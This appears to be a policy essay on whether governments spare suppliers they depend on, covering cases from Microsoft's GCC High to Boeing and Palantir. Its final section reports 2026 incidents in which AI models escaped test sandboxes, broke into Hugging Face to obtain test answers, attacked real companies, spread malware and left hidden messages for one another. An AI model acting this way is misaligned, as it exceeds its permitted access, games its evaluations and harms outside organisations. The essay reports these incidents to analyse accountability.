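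Counting fines can mislead because large companies are more exposed to enforcement. The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated gatekeepers, so a small search engine can favour its own services without risking a fine under that law. A long list of penalties against Google and none against small companies therefore doesn't show that the Commission treats useful companies more harshly. There have been too few decisions so far to properly compare gatekeepers that broke the same rule but differ in how easily people could replace them.

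Some orders could also reduce dependence on a company, making a harsher sanction less disruptive later. A week before the July 2026 fine, the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android features as its own, and to share search data with other search engines (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Mehta's data-sharing order has a similar purpose.

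## Suppliers that governments could not easily replace

When Judge Mehta refused to ban Google's payments, he was worried about what phone makers and browser developers would lose. In other cases, the government is the customer or has to keep a product available because patients or soldiers need it. Officials then must weigh a supplier's failings against disruption to their own work, and some have put their reasons in writing.

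### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft cloud services that American agencies use for some of their most sensitive data. In March 2026 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica used internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews to show how GCC High won federal approval even though the government's reviewers couldn't tell whether it was secure.

The reviewers worked for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services on behalf of all agencies. An agency can vet a service itself and start using it before FedRAMP has finished, as the Justice Department did with GCC High in early 2020. That April, FedRAMP began its own review and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how it encrypts data travelling between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email alone.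 Months later they received a paper that described the encryption strategy but left out where along the route encryption began and ended. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. According to one former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired to assess the product also told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

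Hackers twice used weaknesses in Microsoft's products to attack the government during the review. In 2020 Russian hackers got into federal systems through another company's software, then exploited a flaw that Microsoft had declined to fix despite warnings from one of its engineers. They stole data from several agencies, including the nuclear weapons agency. Former FedRAMP staff noticed no change in Microsoft's behaviour afterwards. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper service that FedRAMP had already approved, and took emails from the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China.

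The second attack did make FedRAMP stricter. After a call from the White House, its interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that he had support to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October 2023 he ended the review after his staff had spent 480 hours on it, and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

By then the Justice Department had been using GCC High for more than three years and couldn't easily give it up. At a meeting that December, its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Microsoft's representative and criticised FedRAMP's work. Other agencies and military contractors had followed the department in adopting GCC High, and some of the contractors worried about losing their contracts if the product failed its review.

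A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. It reported "a lack of confidence" in assessing the system's security, and noted in its summary that refusing approval would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

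Microsoft rejects this account. Writing for the company in *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) said that the approval followed an exhaustive review and that it is normal to approve a service with a plan to fix the remaining problems. John Bergin, Microsoft's representative at the meeting, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams. Nobody has shown that GCC High is insecure, only that Microsoft couldn't satisfy the people responsible for checking it.

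Even so, the summary is unusually direct evidence of a shield effect, because the reviewers gave existing use as a reason for approval. But ProPublica later wrote that FedRAMP approved the product partly because it lacked the resources to continue its review. Officials also had personal interests in the outcome. Rogers would have taken the blame if hackers had broken into a product that she had authorised and FedRAMP had rejected. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unconnected to her decisions.

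The rule that let agencies use GCC High during the review made refusal more expensive each year. Suppose GCC High is worth $2 million a year more to an agency than the best alternative, and switching to another service would cost $30 million. If FedRAMP refuses approval before the agency adopts GCC High, the agency loses $2 million in the first year. If FedRAMP refuses four years later, the agency must also pay to switch, so it loses $32 million in the first year. Microsoft therefore gained from a slow review, whether or not it meant to cause one.

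Agencies may also be growing dependent on AI suppliers. Agreements let them buy ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compares these prices to a free security upgrade that Microsoft once offered the government. Agencies that accepted the upgrade found it hard to leave when the free period ended. FedRAMP, which also reviews cloud AI services, now has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in ten years.

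### Scarce medicines from banned factories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban a foreign factory from sending medicines to the United States. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that since 2013 the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from such bans because it feared shortages. These products came from more than 20 factories, nearly all in India, where inspectors had found problems such as mould, dirty laboratories and falsified tests. The FDA said it had no complete list of exemptions, so the reporters reconstructed one from hundreds of old notices.

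The longest record concerns the Halol factory of Sun Pharma, one of the largest suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. Letters and inspection reports that ProPublica obtained show that inspectors found serious violations there in 2014 and that the FDA declared its products "adulterated" in 2015. Sun repeatedly promised improvements, but inspectors kept finding faults. After an alarming inspection in December 2019, the FDA's drug shortage staff contacted Sun to make sure it would continue producing doxorubicin, a cancer drug. The FDA did not ban the factory's exports until December 2022, and it immediately exempted more than a dozen drugs.

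The exemptions come close to the ideal comparison, in which one regulator responds to the same lapse under different degrees of dependence on the supplier. Based on one set of findings about the factory, the FDA banned the drugs that Americans could get elsewhere and let in those it thought they couldn't. It withdrew exemptions once it no longer feared a shortage, and by June 2025 only five of Sun's drugs still had one. Differences in wealth, lawyers or reputation can't explain this pattern, because the company was the same throughout.

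The list suggests that the FDA exempted the scarcest drugs rather than the safest. Three of the five remaining drugs are injections, which are especially dangerous when contaminated. One is vecuronium bromide, a muscle relaxant used in surgery. Sun had recalled 135,000 vials of it in 2019 because of glass particles.

This leniency may have saved lives. More than 200 important medicines were in short supply around 2010, and Congress then required the FDA to report every year on its response. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of the period, told ProPublica that the alternative might have been a completely unknown manufacturer. Companies also had to do extra tests on exempted drugs, with outside supervision.

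However, the FDA did little to find out whether the exemptions were worth the risk. It didn't routinely test the drugs or search its own database for signs that they were harming people. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. The complaints mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused any of these. Dependence therefore seems to have weakened the ban without leading to the closer monitoring that would have made the exemptions safer.

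The FDA had also helped create its own dependence. It approved more than 250 of Sun's generic drugs from the late 2000s onwards, while the company was accumulating violations. Woodcock said the agency feared lawsuits if it rejected applications because of a company's past.

Doctors and patients didn't know about the exemptions, so they couldn't object. Woodcock said that publicity would have caused "some kind of frenzy". After the reports appeared, two senators from different parties demanded a full list. In July 2026 the FDA proposed rules to expose hidden foreign suppliers and make domestic production easier (Hagstrom and Mizell, 2026, *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*). More domestic production would make a complete ban less harmful in future.

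### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and American airlines couldn't fly it again for about 20 months. Airlines badly wanted the plane, and only Airbus makes a comparable one in large numbers. Their dependence on it didn't stop regulators from grounding it when the danger was this serious and the cause appeared to be in the plane itself.

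Boeing itself fared better in the criminal courts. In January 2021 it admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about software that contributed to the crashes, and it paid a fine of $243.6 million. Three years later, two days before the charge was due to expire, a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, as Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) recounts. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper anti-fraud programme.

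Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the choice of monitor. Under the milder deal that followed, prosecutors dropped the charge, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and to hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing, according to Fortune (2025).

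O'Connor allowed this in November 2025 but plainly disliked it. His opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), finds that the agreement doesn't secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. He called the prosecutors' argument that they might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the crime. But he could not substitute his judgement for theirs unless they had acted in bad faith.

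*Boeing's fraud case shows that some businesses are still too big to fail* (Bhardwaj, 2024) argues that the largest companies keep their government work even after a felony. Prosecutors told the court that they spared Boeing because of the payments, its progress on compliance and their wish for certainty about the result. They did not cite the government's need for Boeing's aircraft, though they may have had reasons they kept to themselves. Dependence is a particularly poor explanation for the change between the two deals, because Boeing was about as hard to replace in 2025 as in 2024. By the second deal, the presidency had changed hands and new officials ran the Justice Department.

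Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to set the agreement aside. Three judges refused, because prosecutors had consulted the families as the law requires and the court had no power to review the dismissal itself (US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The families then asked all the court's judges to hear the case (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

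### Debarment and the largest contractors

A conviction would have exposed Boeing to debarment from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Officials can also suspend a company while they investigate it, but they don't have to do either. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that even when there are grounds for exclusion, officials may instead sign an agreement restricting the company's conduct.

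Critics say some contractors are "too big to debar", because the government relies on them for equipment and services that few others can provide. They often cite BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer. It paid about $400 million in 2010 to settle an American case over its dealings abroad, and won more than $6 billion in federal contracts the following year.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, replied in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that the critics misunderstand what debarment is for. The regulations let officials use it to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, but not to punish past misconduct. If a company has dismissed the people responsible and improved its controls, debarring it would protect nobody, and thousands of innocent employees could suffer.

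Tillipman is right that officials aren't always being lenient when they don't debar a company. But officials who ask what would best protect the government will naturally consider what it would lose without the supplier, and she mentions the critical functions that large contractors support. Her argument may show that favourable treatment of those companies is lawful and even sensible, but it doesn't show that officials would be equally patient with a small company that had reformed just as thoroughly.

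There is little evidence on whether being hard to replace protects a supplier from sanction. In *Suspension and debarment*, written for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Amey reports that none of the 43,000 people and businesses then barred from federal contracts was a large contractor. But there are very few large contractors. If officials barred 1% of contractors regardless of size, they would bar only one of the largest hundred on average, and could easily bar none. A fair test would compare large and small contractors that had committed similar offences and made similar reforms.

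In 1999 the economist Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues studied the share prices of military contractors accused of fraud. Contractors outside the top hundred lost noticeably more of their value than those inside it, which suggests that investors expected officials to punish the largest contractors lightly. But any one fraud is also a smaller part of a large contractor's business, so its shares would tend to fall less even if officials treated all contractors alike.

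Officials do sometimes exclude a major supplier. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended Boeing's rocket business for about 20 months because Boeing had obtained thousands of a competitor's documents. Danielle Brian, of the same watchdog group, welcomed the decision but asked why other contractors had not been suspended for worse offences, such as supplying defective helicopter parts that led to deaths.

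The availability of a substitute may be part of the answer. Lockheed Martin, the competitor, could launch the same satellites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flying in the Face of Reason*, the Air Force also planned to reduce Boeing's advantage by leasing a $220 million launch pad that Lockheed was building. The Air Force suspended only Boeing's rocket units and kept buying aircraft from the rest of the company. As with Sun's factory, the government punished the supplier only where it had an alternative.

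How agencies organise these decisions may also matter. The official who decided on suspensions for the US Air Force gave the Boeing case as an example of his independence. He worked separately from the people who bought equipment and said he had never felt any pressure from them. He was describing his own conduct, but lawyers who advise contractors seem to agree. On JD Supra, a legal commentary site, they list among common misconceptions the belief that a company is too important to exclude.

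### Maven and the school in Minab

The data company Palantir supplies the US military with the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Google was an early partner in the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir took over. The military could therefore change suppliers when the project was new. By March 2026 it was using Maven in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

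On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths. American investigators soon reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary made Maven an official programme with stable funding. Aaj TV's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026) describes this as locking in Maven's long-term use. Three days later, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had picked out the school, Air Force Times reported.

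Accounts of the cause conflict:

- People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error and old data.
- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarised.
- CNN's sources said that senior officers ignored warnings to check old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
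- Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators also blamed excessive reliance on Maven, according to the French site Developpez in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the role of AI as unresolved.

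No official is known to have penalised Palantir, but this is weak evidence that its usefulness protected it. If officers relied too much on the software, the fault may be theirs rather than Palantir's. The department also could not blame Palantir without criticising its own conduct. The Associated Press (2026) found that, more than 120 days after the strike, the department had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, although it had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit a school. Officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to stay silent whether or not they need the supplier. Officials had probably also been preparing the March decision since before the war.

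After the strike, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could be a sensible response to outdated data, but it also makes the military more dependent on such systems while investigators are still disputing what part one of them played. Maven ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, and the department was then punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms rather than over the strike.

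### Two companies that were cut off

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE couldn't make its products without American chips and halted its main operations within a month.

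The ban lasted only about three months. President Trump intervened in May, during trade negotiations with China, after speaking to its president. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. Some American chipmakers had lost a large customer, but the U.S. government had little need for ZTE's products. The reversal shows that a foreign government can get sanctions on a company lifted even when the government that imposed them does not depend on that company.

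A different sanction on ZTE, which Congress passed in August 2018, lasted much longer. Section 889 limited federal purchases from ZTE and certain other Chinese companies. Agencies could buy similar equipment elsewhere, but small telephone companies found it harder to replace what they had already installed. A government can end this kind of dependence by paying the switching costs, and Congress later gave the companies billions of dollars for replacements.

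NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, software that secretly takes control of a phone. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO because foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists, officials and embassy workers. The restrictions were still in force at the start of 2026. The FBI had bought a licence to test Pegasus but said it had never used the software in an investigation, so American officials lost little by acting. NSO's other government customers could still buy from it, and they had more to lose from banning it themselves.

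### What seems to end tolerance

| Case | Substitutes available | Who was harmed | Concealment | Sanction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GCC High | Other cloud services, but expensive to move to | No known victims of a flaw in GCC High | Microsoft's security plan did not mention foreign engineers | FedRAMP ended its review, then approved the product | 14 months until approval |
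| Drugs from banned factories | Too few for the exempted drugs | Possibly patients | Some factories falsified tests, and the FDA kept exemptions quiet | Import bans with exemptions | Years, with exemptions ending as shortages eased |
| Boeing's 737 MAX | Airbus, with long waits for new planes | 346 people killed | Boeing admitted deceiving the regulator | Grounding, fines and a charge that prosecutors later dropped | Grounding: about 20 months; charge: nearly five years |
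| Boeing's rockets | Lockheed Martin | Lockheed Martin | Boeing held a competitor's documents | Suspension from new contracts | About 20 months |
| Palantir's Maven | Unclear | People at a school in Iran | The Pentagon has not published its findings | None known | – |
| ZTE | Other equipment makers | No direct victims | ZTE lied to the Commerce Department | Ban on American supplies | About three months |
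| NSO Group | American agencies barely used it | Journalists, activists and officials | Spyware works in secret | Export restrictions | More than four years |

These are famous cases, not a systematic sample. Journalists are more likely to investigate a powerful company that escaped punishment than a supplier that an agency quietly dropped, so the table probably makes leniency look more common than it is. The companies also differ in so many ways that the seven cases could fit several explanations, so the conditions below are hypotheses. Only in the drug exemptions did a single factor vary while most others stayed the same.

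- *A substitute for the particular product becomes available.* The FDA withdrew exemptions as shortages eased, and the Air Force suspended Boeing where Lockheed could take over. An AI provider might likewise lose a contract for writing software, where it has several competitors, and keep one for a system that nobody else can run.
- *The harm is grave, and people can trace it to the product.* Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two similar crashes. In Minab the harm was also grave, but investigators disagree about the part Maven played. AI providers may benefit from the same uncertainty, because a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the person using it can each blame the others.
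- *The victims can influence the decision.* FedRAMP became stricter after hackers read the commerce secretary's emails. The children killed in Minab were foreigners in a country at war with the United States, and American patients didn't know that their drugs came from banned factories.
- *The supplier deceives the officials who decide on the sanction.* ZTE's lies brought on a far harsher penalty than its original offence had. Deception isn't always enough, though, since the FDA granted exemptions to factories that had falsified records.
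- *Officials who don't use the product make the decision.* The Air Force official who suspended Boeing worked separately from its buyers. FedRAMP had some independence too, but the Justice Department and other users could still put pressure on it.
- *Outsiders find out.* Microsoft had long used engineers in China to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. A security plan that it submitted in February 2025 didn't mention them, although Microsoft says it had disclosed the arrangement. It stopped the practice soon after ProPublica reported it that July, and the department is not known to have imposed any penalty.

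## What followed when AI models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

Early in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and it kept them in an environment with almost no connection to the outside. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that environment and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI has since deactivated.

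Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Its reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seem to be connected to the test, but they also obtained several of the company's internal credentials. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

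According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said at a security conference in August that its staff had spotted an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system. Two days later the agents got out again, and nobody noticed. Staff shut the models down only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's cases and a much larger count

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the test environment was already connected to the internet, so the models did not need to find an unknown flaw to reach it. Anthropic had told the models to attack fictional targets, but one attacked a real company with the same name as its target and took several hundred rows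 of data. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that another model published malicious software that stole credentials from a security company. Two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

A fourth case came to light on 9 September. Muncaster (2026) explains in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic had missed it in its first search of 141,000 transcripts. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to end it, but a fault in the test kept it from stopping. It then got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

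In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models had taken 19 actions to try to hack third parties during safety testing by the British government. It also described an OpenAI incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for both providers. A person familiar with these cases said the providers and testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That makes it harder to decide who was at fault.

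Outsiders found some of the later incidents first. On 4 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and left about 18,000 messages there for one another. OpenAI then confirmed the report.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, and many incidents come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm. The count also rises with the number of tests run. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not solve any other way, so a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

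Some incidents did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI announced it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause presumably delayed the company's work, but nobody had imposed it, and customers could still buy the existing models.

### The victim asks for computing power

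Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A week later he asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for people building defences against such attacks. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes this as an alternative to legal action.

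Dependence on OpenAI is a poor explanation for Delangue's restraint. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion without them.

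Delangue had other reasons to prefer these terms to a lawsuit. He has long argued that AI safety requires openness, and his company's business depends on a community of outside developers, who would have received the records and the computing power. A court might also have awarded much less than $100 million for access to five datasets. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the terms, but if it had, the cost would have been a substantial sanction even without a court ruling.

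### A bill that would not have covered the break-in

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a provider to slow down or shut down a system that had taken a dangerous action its developer did not intend. Providers would have to report such incidents within 15 days. A violation could cost a provider up to $2 million a day. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over a month.

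The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Commercial success would therefore bring a provider under stricter rules. But officials would still decide whether to shut a system down, and they might hesitate if many people relied on it.

The bill also excludes systems that a provider does not offer to others and incidents that occur during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

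By late November the bill was still in committee. One of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a separate shutdown bill quickly, using a procedure that lets any one senator block a bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Because one objection was enough, the failure is little evidence of how many senators wanted to protect AI companies.

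### State officials and a lawsuit

On 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve its records and asked for internal messages and logs. They also wanted it to stop this kind of testing until it could show it could contain the models (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). On 24 August Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents.

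The attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. This fits the theory that dependence protects a product from a ban more than a provider from other sanctions. But the break-in came from a test, so stopping the tests was the obvious demand whether or not anyone in those states needed ChatGPT. Concern for the industry had some influence. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall says in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that states must protect consumers while encouraging innovation and keeping America competitive. That is closer to Lindblom's account of officials who need companies to invest than to a fear of losing one product.

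Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Such a law suits cases in which a company has misled its customers. It is less clear how the law applies to an internal test that harmed another business, unless OpenAI had made false claims about its safeguards.

The first known lawsuit over the break-in came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group that OpenAI's models had not attacked. LASST sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the company broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone else to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

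LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST probably still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST was not the victim, so OpenAI may argue that LASST cannot rely on it.

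LASST, a group with no apparent need for OpenAI's goodwill, sued the company. Hugging Face chose not to, although its claim would have been more straightforward. The difference may have little to do with dependence on OpenAI, because LASST exists to bring test cases.

### Questions from Washington and Brussels

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and made the investigation public around the start of October. On 15 October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. The commission wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The commission enforces consumer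 protection law, so it may face the same difficulty as Alabama in applying that law to a break-in at another business.

On 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Union's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models, without naming the companies. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

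Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, because the act exempts some research. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules. If the office closes its file without a fine, this uncertainty may be one reason.

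| Who responded | First step | Furthest known step by early December 2026 | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Police report in July | Request for records and $100 million of computing power | Request to OpenAI |
| House sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced on 23 July | Still in committee | Proposed law |
| State attorneys general | Letter on 3 August | Alabama's subpoena on 24 August | Inquiry |
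| FTC | Investigation begun in the summer | Subpoenas and a demand for testimony in October | Inquiry |
| LASST | Lawsuit on 29 September | No known ruling | Private claim |
| EU AI Office | Review of voluntary documents | Formal requests for information, made public in October | Inquiry |

None of these steps is a penalty. An inquiry takes up a company's time, adds legal fees and may frighten customers or investors, but it doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. As far as is publicly known, no authority had fined or charged either provider over the break-ins by early December.

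Five months is too short to conclude that the authorities are being lenient. The obvious precedent is the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released onto the early internet in November 1988. It spread to thousands of computers and disabled many of them. Although the disruption was nationwide and prosecutors had a named suspect, they did not charge him until July 1989.

The inquiries became more formal in the autumn, after reports of many more incidents. This could mean that officials become less tolerant after repeated lapses. But the FTC had started its inquiry in the summer, and the AI Office could not use its powers before August, so ordinary procedure may explain much of the timing.

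### Would another company have faced charges?

On 3 August, Schneier brought up the Morris worm and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that a similar intrusion by a foreign state would probably count as cyber-espionage. He expected it to lead eventually to an indictment or sanctions.

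But KQED had asked Chaudhry to imagine a state that broke in intentionally. His answer reflects a difference in intent as well as nationality, so it is weak evidence of how officials treat useful companies. In Schneier's example, the break-in is still an accident and only the company is different. But American officials would suspect a Chinese company of working for a rival government, which could produce a crisis even if millions of Americans relied on its model. A better comparison would be an obscure American start-up whose product nobody relied on.

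Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent against either OpenAI or the start-up. *AI Gone Rogue*, an article by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) for the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. One clause covers damage caused recklessly, and the lawyers think a prosecutor could use it against a company that switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model with a link to the outside.

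That clause, as quoted, still begins with a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. It lowers the standard of intent for the damage, but apparently not for the access. OpenAI told its models to hack, but nobody has shown that it intended them to leave the test environment. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI model carries out the intrusion.

The precedents don't settle this because they involve software that was sent out deliberately. Morris released a program that he intended to enter other people's computers, though he had not meant to do so much damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which Porsche sent a remote software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. OpenAI's models, by contrast, entered Hugging Face's computers after getting out of an environment where OpenAI had tried to contain them.

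The earlier escape is probably the most damaging fact for OpenAI. If staff knew that agents had already got out and let them continue without adequate controls, a prosecutor could argue that the company accepted the risk of another break-in. LASST makes a similar allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. If prosecutors obtain strong evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and still decline to act, the legal obstacles will be a less convincing excuse.

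Limited damage and voluntary disclosure would also have counted in the start-up's favour. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered its public files. Officials may want to reward companies that come forward, since prosecuting them could discourage others from disclosing. Anthropic deserves more credit for disclosure than OpenAI, because two of its three victims would probably never have known about the break-ins otherwise. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and begun to reconstruct it.

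Many commentators have pointed to a gap in California's incident-reporting law. Providers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only if these cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. So California could not have punished OpenAI under that law for keeping quiet. The gap doesn't explain the lack of criminal charges, because it doesn't make hacking legal. It matters more for detection, because other providers may have had similar incidents and told nobody.

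Politics helped create such gaps. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before signing this one, which its sponsor had softened after the industry objected. Alex Bores, who sponsored a similar law in New York, said the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final version. These gaps would be part of a shield effect only if officials gave way because they feared losing what the companies provide.

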